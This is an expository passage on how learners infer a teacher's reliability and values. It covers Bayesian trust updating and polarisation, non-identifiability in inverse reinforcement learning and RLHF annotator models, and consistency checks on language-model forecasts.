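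The same shortcut can split a community into opposing groups. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019), 50 simulated learners occasionally received evidence about a true statement and, once confident enough, sometimes told their neighbours what they thought. When the evidence was right 66% of the time, learners that communicated and updated their trust approached the truth fastest on average, but those that communicated with fixed trust later overtook them. In some runs, the trust-updating learners split into groups with stable, opposed beliefs. Each group had come to see the other as reliably wrong, so hearing the other group's opinion made it more confident in its own. This did not happen when the evidence was very accurate.

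Factions can form even if nobody regards anyone else as a liar. *Comment on “Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization”* describes a simulation of 200 agents investigating three questions. Each agent gave less weight to evidence from agents whose beliefs differed from its own. Some agents found the right answer to all three questions, while others formed factions that were each wrong about at least one question.

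### Why unlimited answers may not settle the question

With the exact method, a learner eventually believes a source that never wavers. Real sources do waver, and then even unlimited answers may not be enough to tell the learner whether a statement is true. Suppose a teacher answers the same question repeatedly, with independent errors, and let *ρ* be the long-run share of "true" answers. The learner can estimate *ρ* as precisely as it likes by continuing to ask, but a share of 70% could mean that the statement is true and *b* = 0.7, or that it is false and *a* = 0.7.

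Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, derive what a Bayesian believes after infinitely many signals of this kind. Let *π* be the initial probability that the statement is true. Let f<sub>T</sub>(*ρ*) be the probability density that the learner initially gave to a long-run share of *ρ* if the statement is true, and f<sub>F</sub>(*ρ*) the density it gave to the same share if the statement is false. As long as the learner considered every share possible in both cases, its belief approaches

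1 / [1 + ((1 − *π*)/*π*) × f<sub>F</sub>(*ρ*)/f<sub>T</sub>(*ρ*)].

The number of answers doesn't appear in this formula. Chance variation disappears in the long run, so an infinite sequence of answers has the same effect as a single observation of *ρ*. The strength of that evidence depends on two densities that the learner chose before hearing any answers.

For the Olsson learner, f<sub>T</sub>(*ρ*) = 2*ρ* and f<sub>F</sub>(*ρ*) = 2(1 − *ρ*). Suppose again that it starts out 95% sure of a false statement, but the teacher now denies the statement only 70% of the time, so that *ρ* = 0.3. As the learner keeps listening, its belief in the statement approaches 1/[1 + (0.05/0.95) × (1.4/0.6)], or 89%, even though the teacher is right 70% of the time and the learner makes no error in its calculations. Merdes and colleagues note that the prior for reliability, in contrast to the prior for the hypothesis,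 does not "wash out" as evidence accumulates. But when the learner is uncertain about reliability in this way, the prior for the hypothesis does not wash out either.

Economists often assume that people who see the same evidence will end up agreeing. This assumption rests on a theorem that Leonard Savage published in 1954, which applies to learners that know in advance how their signals depend on the truth. If a learner is certain that its teacher is right 75% of the time, it expects the long-run share of "true" answers to be 75% if a statement is true and 25% if it is false, so it can use the share to work out which is the case. Acemoglu and colleagues object to how such a learner responds to any other share. If 60% of a million answers are "true", the learner becomes certain that the statement is true, because 60% is closer to 75% than to 25%. It attributes the discrepancy to chance, even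 though a teacher with 75% reliability would almost never produce that share, whether the statement was true or false.

People don't usually reason like that. Inspectors who find nuclear residue at three sites in a country may well conclude that the country has a secret weapons programme. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that if the inspectors find residue everywhere they look, they will begin to suspect their instruments or the local geology. A learner that can come to distrust its evidence in this way must consider the surprising shares possible from the start, and the formula then applies to it.

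### How two learners can agree on the evidence and still disagree

Acemoglu and colleagues use an example with two possible states to show how much disagreement a little doubt can produce. Two learners hear the same endless series of answers from a teacher about whether a statement is true. The first starts with a probability of 1/3 that it is true and expects the teacher to be right 75% of the time, while the second starts with 2/3 and expects 76%. Each is 99% sure that the teacher's accuracy is within a quarter of a percentage point of the figure it expects. Each leaves a 1% chance that the answers are unrelated to the truth, in which case any long-run share of "true" answers is equally likely. The priors of 1/3 and 2/3 come from the paper, but the figures for accuracy and doubt are illustrative.

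| Long-run share of "true" | Final belief of the learner who expects 75% | Final belief of the learner who expects 76% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 1/3 | almost 1 | 2/3 |
| 75% | almost 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 25% | almost 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 24% | 1/3 | almost 0 | 1/3 |
| Anything not close to these | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

When the share is 75%, the learner who expected 76% concludes that the answers are uninformative and returns to its prior, because it thinks an informative teacher would have said "true" between 75.75% and 76.25% of the time. Whatever the share turns out to be, the learners' beliefs end up at least about 1/3 apart. Reducing the 1% doubt doesn't reduce this disagreement, and neither does bringing their expectations closer together, as long as each learner's range of likely accuracies stays narrower than the gap between their expectations.

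Each learner expects to find out the truth and expects the other not to, and each predicts an average disagreement of 5/9. These expectations can change how they act. Suppose an asset will pay 1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the learner with the prior of 2/3 can buy it from the other for 1/3, which is what the owner thinks it is worth. Buying now brings an expected gain of 1/3. If the buyer waits, it expects to find out with probability 2/3 that the asset pays, while the owner is still willing to sell for 1/3. The expected gain from waiting is therefore 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, so the buyer waits. If both expected to learn the truth, the buyer would gain nothing by waiting, because the owner would by then demand the asset's full value.

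Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a learner who is nearly certain how its teacher behaves can still expect to find the truth. As the learner's doubt about the teacher shrinks to zero, the probability it gives to ending up almost certain of the right answer approaches 1. This is because the learner gives almost no probability to a false statement producing a share near the one it expects from a true statement, so seeing such a share leaves it almost certain that the statement is true.

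But this result describes what the learner expects given its own prior, which may be wrong. If the teacher is right 70% of the time, both learners in the example end up back where they started, although each was 99% sure that it would learn the answer. The outcome is worse if a teacher with a bad textbook calls a false statement true 75% of the time. The learner who expects 75% accuracy then becomes almost certain that the statement is true, and no later answer will correct it.

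Agreement is a stronger requirement than learning, because each learner must also be confident that the other will find the truth. For any model in which the learners know how the signals work, Acemoglu and colleagues construct an arbitrarily small doubt that makes both learners almost certain their disagreement will last. Not every small doubt has this effect. It depends on the tails of a learner's distribution, meaning how improbable the learner considers shares that are some distance from the one it expects.

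Suppose two learners give a statement even odds, one expects the teacher to be right 70% of the time and the other 80%, and the long-run share of "true" answers is 70%. For the learner who expected 80%, the share is 10 points lower than expected if the statement is true, and 50 points higher than the expected 20% if it is false. If that learner's distribution over the teacher's reliability has thin tails, as a normal distribution does, the larger gap becomes vanishingly improbable compared with the smaller one as the learner's uncertainty shrinks. The learner then concludes that the statement is true, in agreement with the other learner. With thick tails, the density falls only as a power of the distance. If it falls with the square of the distance, the larger gap remains 25 times less likely than the smaller one however little uncertainty there is, so the learner's confidence that the statement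 is true stops at 25/26, or about 96%.

A gap of four percentage points is much smaller than one of 1/3, and in this thick-tailed case it shrinks as the learners' expectations converge. Large disagreements like the one in the table require learners that completely discard evidence when it differs slightly from what they expected. Still, thick tails are common, arising for instance when someone believes that errors follow a normal distribution but doesn't know their spread.

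Disagreement may also take time to appear. Early on, both learners use the answers only to tell a high share from a low one, and they agree on that. Distinguishing 75% from 76% takes many more answers. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the doubt is small enough, the learners' beliefs stay close for any chosen length of time before they separate. In one of their calculations, where the doubt and the width of the expected range are both one in a thousand, the expected disagreement falls at first, then starts to grow rapidly after about 30 signals.

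### How people judge a source by what it claims

People infer a source's reliability partly from how expected its claim is. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) gave participants short scenarios on several topics. In one, Michael, who is either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, recommends treating a severe cough with either plenty to drink, which participants would expect, or Valium, which they would not. Some participants rated how convincing the claim was, from 0 to 10, before and after learning who made it. Others rated the source's reliability before and after learning the claim. The researchers ran both versions with volunteers, mostly recruited through Lund University, and again with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. The table gives the average changes, with the range of the 95% most probable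 values in brackets.

| | Lund volunteers | Mechanical Turk workers |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated claims | 99 | 79 |
| Change in belief, reliable source | +1.84 (1.37 to 2.30) | +2.23 (1.76 to 2.70) |
| Change in belief, unreliable source | −0.72 (−1.15 to −0.29) | −1.73 (−2.28 to −1.18) |
| People who rated sources | 131 | 79 |
| Change in trust, expected claim | +0.45 (0.18 to 0.74) | +0.51 (0.20 to 0.83) |
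| Change in trust, unexpected claim | −1.12 (−1.43 to −0.80) | −0.20 (−0.64 to 0.22) |

Expected claims raised trust in both groups, but unexpected claims clearly lowered it only among the Lund volunteers. One possible reason is that the Mechanical Turk workers found the unexpected claims less surprising. Before hearing about any source, they rated these claims at 4.31 on average, compared with 2.96 in the Lund sample. If we read the ratings loosely as probabilities, 4.31 is close to the point where the Bovens–Hartmann model with a coin-flipping source predicts no change in trust.

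Belief in a claim fell when an unreliable source endorsed it. Collins and colleagues take this as support for Olsson's model, since in the Bovens–Hartmann model the worst possible source is merely uninformative. But participants first rated each claim without knowing its source, and they may have imagined an ordinary, fairly credible speaker. Learning that the speaker was a drug addict could have lowered their rating even if they didn't think he was reliably wrong.

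A further experiment with 416 people did not mention reliability. Participants imagined overhearing a source make an expected or an unexpected claim, then rated a second, neutral claim by the same source, for example that a new medicine prevents heart attacks. They rated the second claim 0.64 points higher after an expected claim than after an unexpected one (0.24 to 1.05). A comparison group that saw only the second claim rated it 0.09 points lower than the group that first saw an expected claim, and 0.56 points higher than the group that first saw an unexpected one. Neither difference was decisive by the researchers' criterion. The experiment supports the idea that people carry an impression of a source from one claim to the next, but it doesn't establish how much of the effect comes from gaining trust and how much from losing it.

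### Is this circular?

The exact method lets a learner use its beliefs to judge a teacher, and use that judgement to revise the same beliefs, without counting anything twice. The learner considers every combination of statement and teacher, checks how well each one predicted the report, and uses each report once. The shortcut is more prone to circular reasoning. A "true" report makes the statement more believable, and the next "true" report then earns the teacher extra trust for agreeing with a belief that the teacher itself produced. In the Olsson example, this is why three such reports take the learner to 90%, when the exact method gives 80%.

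Judging a speaker without using one's own expectations would often be worse. Someone who hears that the earth is flat would have to trust the speaker as much as before until they could check the claim independently. Von Sydow and colleagues point out that such checks can establish the reliability of something like a pregnancy test, but are often unavailable for what we read or hear from others. A surprising claim is also evidence of unreliability if the learner's expectations are better than chance and don't come from the speaker.

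Collins and colleagues warn that judging sources this way can encourage political polarisation, because it applies to far more cases than a record of proven errors does. In their experiments, participants doubted the unexpected claims but did not know them to be false. People who judge this way can distrust an opponent without ever catching them in a mistake.

A learner with wrong expectations is worse off, because it can apply the same rule correctly and still lose trust in a reliable teacher. Merdes and colleagues give the example of Anna, who believes that vaccines don't cause autism and sees an acquaintance claim online that they do. If she gives his claim a 10% chance and starts with 60% trust in the simple model above, her trust in him falls to 23%. Suppose another reader is 90% sure that vaccines do cause autism and hears a doctor deny it. If he also starts with 60% trust, his trust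 in the doctor falls to 23% too. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, but Anna's expectation may rest on medical research that is independent of her acquaintance. If the other reader got his expectation from that same acquaintance, he is judging a better source by an unreliable one, and he may trust the doctor less each time she disagrees.

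## Do a teacher's choices reveal more than its statements?

A teacher can show what is good without stating anything, by choosing between options or by doing a task while the learner watches. Language model developers use such choices when they ask people which of two answers is better and train a model on the results. Inferring what someone values from how they act is called inverse reinforcement learning.

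Values alone don't determine how someone acts. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts writing a month before the deadline, and still misses it because the paper takes longer than expected. A learner that thought the student was acting sensibly might wrongly conclude that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them. If it thought the student cared too much about the short term, it might wrongly conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

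We can therefore explain behaviour using two parts, a reward and a planner. The reward assigns each outcome a number for how much the teacher values it. The planner turns those values into choices, and includes the teacher's beliefs, habits, biases and slips. For the chemistry teacher, the content corresponds to the reward and reliability to the planner. Unlike a verdict of "true" or "false", choices can show how strongly a teacher prefers something, but the learner still sees only the combined result of the reward and the planner.

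### Strong preferences or careful choices?

Work on learning from comparisons usually assumes a logistic choice rule, as *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) does. If options A and B have rewards *R*(A) and *R*(B), the chance that the teacher chooses A is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−*β*(*R*(A) − *R*(B))</sup>).

The inverse temperature *β* measures how closely the teacher's choices follow the rewards. A teacher with *β* = 0 picks either option with equal probability, and one with a very large *β* almost always picks the better option. For any positive *β*, mistakes are rarer when the gap between the rewards is larger.

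Because the rule multiplies *β* by the gap, the teacher's choices reveal only the product. A teacher with *β* = 1 and a reward gap of 2 chooses A 88% of the time, and so does a teacher with *β* = 2 and a gap of 1. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in competitive games, where multiplying the rewards and the randomness of the players' choices by the same number does not change the predicted behaviour.

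The learner can still compare the gaps. If the teacher also chooses B over C 73% of the time, *β* times the second gap is 1, so the gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C. A learner that knew *β* could calculate the size of each gap. In that case, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, a teacher who makes mistakes reveals more than one who doesn't. A perfect teacher would always choose A over B and B over C, which shows the order of the options but not the size of the gaps. This advantage depends on the mistakes following the logistic rule.

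The scale of the rewards doesn't matter if the learner only wants the best option, since doubling every reward doesn't change which is highest. The scale does matter when the teacher is more reliable about some things than others. Suppose an annotator values accuracy and clarity equally, with a reward gap of 1 for each, but accuracy is harder to judge, so *β* is 0.5 for accuracy and 2 for clarity. The annotator picks the clearer of two equally accurate answers 88% of the time, and the more accurate of two equally clear answers 62% of the time. A learner that assumed *β* = 1 for both would infer a gap of 2 for clarity and 0.5 for accuracy, and wrongly conclude that clarity matters four times as much.

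The logistic rule with a positive *β* also assumes that the teacher is more likely to choose the better option in every pair. This rules out systematic error, as did the assumption that the chemistry teacher was right more often than wrong on each question. If annotators habitually choose the longer answer, the learner will infer that they value length.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) allows for such habits by adding a default, which pulls the teacher towards one option whatever the rewards are. It also lets the teacher's attention, which takes the place of *β*, vary from pair to pair. The logarithm of the odds of choosing A is then attention times the reward gap, plus the default. If the teacher chooses A 88% of the time, this sum is 2, and all of these accounts fit:

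| Account | Attention | Reward of A minus reward of B | Default towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference for A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Weaker preference, more attention | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| No preference | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Preference for B | 1 | −1 | 3 |

The paper proves that for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults fits the choices exactly. It concludes that neither more comparisons of the same kind, nor a larger model, nor a Bayesian prior can by itself recover what people would prefer on reflection. Ruling out defaults would show the learner which option in each pair the teacher prefers. But as long as attention can vary between pairs, the learner still couldn't tell which preferences are stronger.

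### Any behaviour fits any values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner that can already predict what a person would do in every possible situation, so further observation would add nothing. Even then, the person's behaviour is compatible with every possible reward, because any reward can be combined with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces that behaviour.

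Here are three extreme accounts of the graduate student, along with the ordinary one:

| Account | What the student values | How the student chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 1 for whatever the student does, 0 for anything else | Always takes the action with the highest reward |
| Perverse planner | −1 for whatever the student does, 0 for anything else | Always takes the action with the lowest reward |
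| Indifferent planner | 0 for everything | Acts as the student does, whatever the rewards |
| Ordinary account | Finishing on time and sleeping | Tries to achieve both, but underestimates how long writing takes |

All four accounts make the same predictions, but they have conflicting implications for how to help the student. On the first, the student needs no help. On the second, the student would be better off doing anything else, and on the third, nothing would make any difference. The ordinary account can also be reversed, so that the student wants to finish late and lose sleep but is as bad at this as the real student is at finishing on time.

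A learner that can't exclude any reward also can't rule out doing serious harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result about corrupted reward signals, which implies that whatever the learner does, there is some reward on which it loses at least half as much as it possibly could. Suppose one of two buttons is worth 1 and the other −1, and the learner doesn't know which is which. If it presses the wrong one, it loses 2 compared with pressing the right one. If it flips a coin, it loses 1 on average, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller expected loss.

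### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

A natural response is to choose the simplest account that fits the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns a program for any account that fits into a program for the behaviour. So no program for such an account can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.

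The three extreme accounts are hardly longer than that program, so they are among the simplest available. For example, we can write the perfect planner's reward by taking the program for the behaviour and adding an instruction to return 1 if an action matches its output and 0 otherwise. A mirror image is about as simple as the original because it only reverses the signs of the reward and the planner.

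Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the ordinary account is probably more complex, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Behaviour alone doesn't determine which actions count as biased, and people from different cultures explain the same actions differently. This part of the argument is informal, and they call its conclusion a conjecture, but the result about mirror images doesn't depend on it.

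One objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the correct account is a single character long. Armstrong and Mindermann respond by considering only languages that can express basic operations briefly, such as finding a maximum or reversing a sign. Small differences in length can still matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves an account's probability for each extra binary digit, so ten extra digits would make an account about a thousand times less probable. A language with a shorter command for maximising than for minimising could therefore favour the ordinary account over its mirror image. But anyone who chose the language for that reason would be assuming that people try to get what they want, rather than learning it from their behaviour.

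Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Limiting only the complexity of the reward still permits the indifferent planner, whose reward is zero everywhere. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three extreme accounts, but not combinations of them. For example, it would still permit an account in which the student is a perfect planner in some situations and an indifferent one in others.

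Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These are anchors in the sense used earlier. Because people often agree about each other's motives and mistakes, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must already share such assumptions.

In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that only one pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been playing as if he holds them. Alice calls. She may want to win money and think, based on the odds, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. If we could read the procedure in Alice's head, we might see whether she calculates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But we would first have to know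 what the symbols in that procedure refer to, which is hard to establish in a human brain.

### What stays hidden when the planner is known

Skalse and colleagues show that a teacher's actions may leave the reward ambiguous in two ways, even if the learner has unlimited data and knows exactly how the teacher turns values into choices.

One of these is called potential shaping. Imagine adding a payment for entering a room and an equal charge for leaving it. The two cancel, so they don't change which route is best. In general, if an action *a* takes the teacher from state *s* to state *s*′, the learner can replace the reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) with

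*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where *γ* is the factor by which the teacher discounts each later step, and Φ can assign any number to each state. This changes the total for every route from the same starting point by the same amount, so the teacher's actions can't reveal Φ. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) confirms that richer data of the same kind doesn't remove the ambiguity.

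The other arises when actions have uncertain results. Suppose pressing a button takes the teacher to a red room half the time and to a blue room half the time, and the teacher acts as if pressing it is worth 5. Each room may be worth 5, or one may be worth 10 and the other nothing. The learner doesn't need to know which, as long as the button keeps working the same way. But if it moves to a building where the button always leads to the blue room, its estimate of the button's value could be badly wrong. Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever the probabilities of an action's results change, rewards that fit the old behaviour perfectly can imply any value for that action.

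If the teacher also compared the two rooms directly, the learner could find out whether they are equally good. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that using two kinds of data leaves less ambiguity than using either alone when each excludes possibilities that the other allows. They add that most kinds of data seem to leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so observing the teacher in several environments may be more useful. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant.

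These results assume that the learner knows how the teacher chooses in each environment. If a teacher plans well in familiar buildings and badly in new ones, a learner that assumes the teacher plans the same way in both will attribute the change in behaviour to the reward.

### What a wrong model of the teacher costs

The usual normative assumption is that the teacher is roughly rational, which often means that it follows the logistic rule. This excludes the perverse planner, but no model of human choice is exactly right. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that researchers will never eliminate errors in these models, except possibly in very narrow domains, and so need to know how much the errors distort what the learner infers.

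Researchers disagree about how much a small error in the learner's model of the teacher matters. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that a very mild error in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a similar result but are more optimistic. When actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, they can construct a teacher whose behaviour is as close as they like to the model's in every situation, yet whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. They do this by changing the probabilities of only the actions that appear in the data. Hong and colleagues think this case is unlikely in practice, because a real driver who often turned the wheel by 31 degrees would presumably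 also turn it by 31.1 degrees fairly often.

They therefore add a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly requires that raising the reward of an option the teacher already prefers never makes the teacher prefer something else. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most 2/*c* times the average divergence between the model and the teacher's real behaviour, where *c* measures how strongly the condition holds. In tests with simulated biases and with a bias taken from human demonstrations, small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the reward.

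This is a good reason to keep improving models of human choice, but it doesn't solve the identification problem, because Hong and colleagues assume that the correct model would determine the reward uniquely. The learner also can't calculate the bound from the choices alone, because the divergence depends on how the teacher really chooses given the true reward.

A bias can even be useful if the learner knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person can try to reach one of two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the learner finds out nothing about the rewards. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so a learner who knows about the optimism can tell which one is larger.

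### Learning a teacher's biases

If the learner knows what the teacher wants in some tasks, it can use those tasks to study how the teacher plans. For example, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers a player serving in a game, who presumably wants to win. If researchers set the reward to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and also restrict the form the server's beliefs can take, they can infer what the server believes each action will lead to.

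Shah and colleagues tested this approach on simulated teachers that moved around a grid towards good squares and away from bad ones. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type also had a version that made random errors in its choices. A neural network learned to imitate a teacher's planning from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, and the researchers used it to infer the rewards behind 1,000 more.

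They also tried training the network to imitate a perfect planner, then learning the planner and the rewards together without any known rewards. For comparison, they included learners that assumed a fixed kind of teacher. The table shows the reward available from acting on each learner's conclusions, as a share of the maximum, averaged over the 12 teachers.

| Method | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
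| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn both together, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Assume random errors of the logistic kind | 79.7% |
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Learn both together, without that starting point | 2.6% |

The last row shows that the theoretical problem arises in practice. The learner that did not assume the teacher was close to rational drew almost worthless conclusions about the reward, but it made the best predictions. After the walls were moved, it correctly predicted the perfect teacher's next action 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the learner that started from a perfect planner. A learner that chose the account of the teacher that best predicted the teacher's actions would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

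The neural network that learned the biases only approximated planning, which reduced the reward it recovered. For the perfect teacher, an exact planning model recovered 98% of the maximum reward, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. The exact model also did well with most of the biased teachers, as long as they made no random errors. Overconfident teachers, for example, still headed for the best square, and finding that square was nearly enough in these tasks. But when an otherwise rational teacher made random errors, the exact model recovered only 9%. In this experiment, ignoring noise did more harm than ignoring most of the biases, though this could differ in tasks where a biased teacher never reaches the best outcome.

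Both successful methods assume that the teacher plans the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may have different biases in different areas. For example, a student who underestimates how long papers take may be good at estimating how long dinner takes to cook. The method with known rewards also needs someone to correctly specify what the teacher wanted in the training tasks.

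### Estimating reliability from preference data

Similar assumptions appear in recent work on the people who compare language models' answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, researchers commonly represent reliability by giving each annotator a separate *β*. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* treats these values as known, while *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) includes a procedure for estimating them. If all annotators share the same rewards, the learner can at least tell that one has twice the *β* of another. Without that assumption, an annotator who chooses more consistently may be more careful or may just have stronger preferences.

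In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) also allow *β* to be negative, so that the learner can reverse the choices of an annotator who consistently picks the worse option. They prove that if the annotators' comparisons overlap enough and the largest trust value is fixed at 1 in absolute value, the choices determine the reward up to an added constant and a change of sign. The sign remains ambiguous because of the mirror-image problem: reversing every reward and every annotator's *β* gives the same predictions. The method starts with all rewards at zero and all annotators weighted equally, so the majority sets the initial direction. It found the right sign in about 99% of simulated cases in which most annotators were reliable. If most were adversarial, it would tend to learn the reverse of the true reward.

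*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates annotators' reliability together with the correct answer to each comparison, and explicitly assumes that a true preference exists. On a controversial topic, an annotator with unusual values could therefore look unreliable. Individual annotators may also lack a settled preference. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the median annotator in the PRISM dataset gave conflicting scores on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated.

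Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, try to separate how good an answer is from how much opinions of it vary. They give each answer an average reward *r* and a spread *s*. The chance that people prefer one answer to another depends on the difference between the averages divided by the combined spread. Doubling every *r* and *s* leaves that chance unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine the scale.

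Their solution is to ask whether each answer exceeds two fixed standards of quality, for example a low one at 0 and a high one at 1. Assuming a normal distribution, if an answer meets the low standard 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time, then *r* = 1 and *s* = 1. If it meets the low standard 69% of the time and the high one 50% of the time, then *r* = 1 and *s* = 2. Two standards therefore determine both numbers for every answer. The method improved results on four datasets of real preferences.

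The proof assumes that the judgements about quality come from the same underlying opinions as the comparisons. Existing datasets usually lack such judgements, so Fang and colleagues generated them for the experiments using other reward models and language-model judges. If those models systematically overrate long answers, their judgements will carry the same error into the estimates of what people value.

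## What do a teacher's inconsistencies show?

A learner can check a teacher's answers against one another without using any other source. It can repeat a question, ask different questions whose answers must be consistent, or look for answers that depart from the teacher's pattern on similar cases.

Repeating a question reveals random variation in a teacher's answers but misses any error the teacher makes every time, and some teachers rarely change their answers. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked the language model GPT-OSS-120B for the probabilities of next-day stock movements. They asked each question five times, in separate sessions, and 95% of the answers were identical all five times. A learner that only repeated its questions would have found little wrong with this teacher, even though the teacher's answers to related questions often contradicted each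 other.

### A statement and its negation

Suppose a teacher judges 100 statements, such as "copper conducts electricity", and separately judges their negations, such as "copper does not conduct electricity". Exactly one statement in each pair is true, so a perfect teacher would always call one true and the other false. This teacher does so for 88 pairs but contradicts itself on the other 12.

Each contradictory pair contains exactly one error, because the teacher called both statements true when one is false, or both false when one is true. Each consistent pair contains either no errors or two, because a teacher that is wrong about one statement is also wrong about the other. If *k* of the 88 consistent pairs are wrong, the teacher made 12 + 2*k* errors, so between 12 and 188 of its 200 answers are wrong (6% to 94%).

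A more consistent teacher would leave an even wider range, because with *c* contradictory pairs, the number of errors lies between *c* and 200 − *c*. A teacher that contradicts itself on every pair is wrong exactly half the time, while one that never contradicts itself could be entirely right or entirely wrong.

Orientation does limit the number of errors. The 200 statements include 100 truths and 100 falsehoods, so the teacher makes 100*a* + 100(1 − *b*) errors, which is less than 100 whenever *a* < *b*. Because the number of errors must also be even here, the maximum falls from 188 to 98, but the teacher may still be almost perfect or barely better than chance.

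The pairs also provide something that ordinary verdicts do not. Exactly half of the statements must be true, so the learner knows that *m* = 0.5, and the equation for *q* becomes *q* = (*a* + *b*)/2. Suppose the teacher said "true" to both members of ten contradictory pairs and "false" to both members of the other two. It then said "true" 108 times out of 200, so *a* + *b* = 1.08. These are some of the accounts that remain:

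| Consistent pairs that are wrong | *a* | *b* | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 12 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 52 |
| 43 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 98 |
| 88 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 188 |

For a perfect teacher, *a* + *b* = 1, so the learner has discovered that this teacher leans towards saying "true". But *b* − *a*, which measures how well the teacher tells truths from falsehoods, could still be anything from −0.88 to 0.88. The same check would separate the lenient teacher from the perfect one, because the lenient teacher would say "true" to both members of about 20 pairs in 100 and the perfect teacher would never do so. The overall share of "true" verdicts could not separate them.

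Estimating the error rate from the contradictions could give a figure that is far too low if we assume that errors on the two members of a pair are independent. Under that assumption, if each answer is wrong with probability *e*, a pair is contradictory with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). Setting this equal to 0.12 gives an error rate of about 6.4% or 93.6%. A learner with orientation would choose the lower rate and conclude that about 13 of the 200 answers are wrong. But a teacher whose textbook says that copper is an insulator will get both copper statements wrong, and the assumption of independence excludes this kind of error.

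### Contradictions in AI systems

The same reasoning applies to AI systems whose answers nobody can yet check. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a system that forecasts a 50% chance that Argentina will win the World Cup. It should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which.

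One study tested two language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, on 380 forecasting questions with 1,220 variants in total. The researchers scored each violation of a logical rule from 0 to 1 and counted scores above 0.2 as strong. For example, a violation is strong if the probabilities a model gives for an event and its negation add up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
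|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts for successive years move in the only possible direction (sports records, for instance, can't get worse) | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Fluri and colleagues also asked identical questions four times to find out how much of this was noise. Random variation accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations. Most of the contradictions were therefore errors that repetition alone would have missed.

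Logical checks can find errors even in systems that outperform every human. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or reflecting a board with no pawns and no possibility of castling does not change who should win. In a test of 200,000 such positions, Fluri and colleagues found that the program's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases. An amateur who doesn't know how good either position is can still see that at least one of the two ratings must be wrong.

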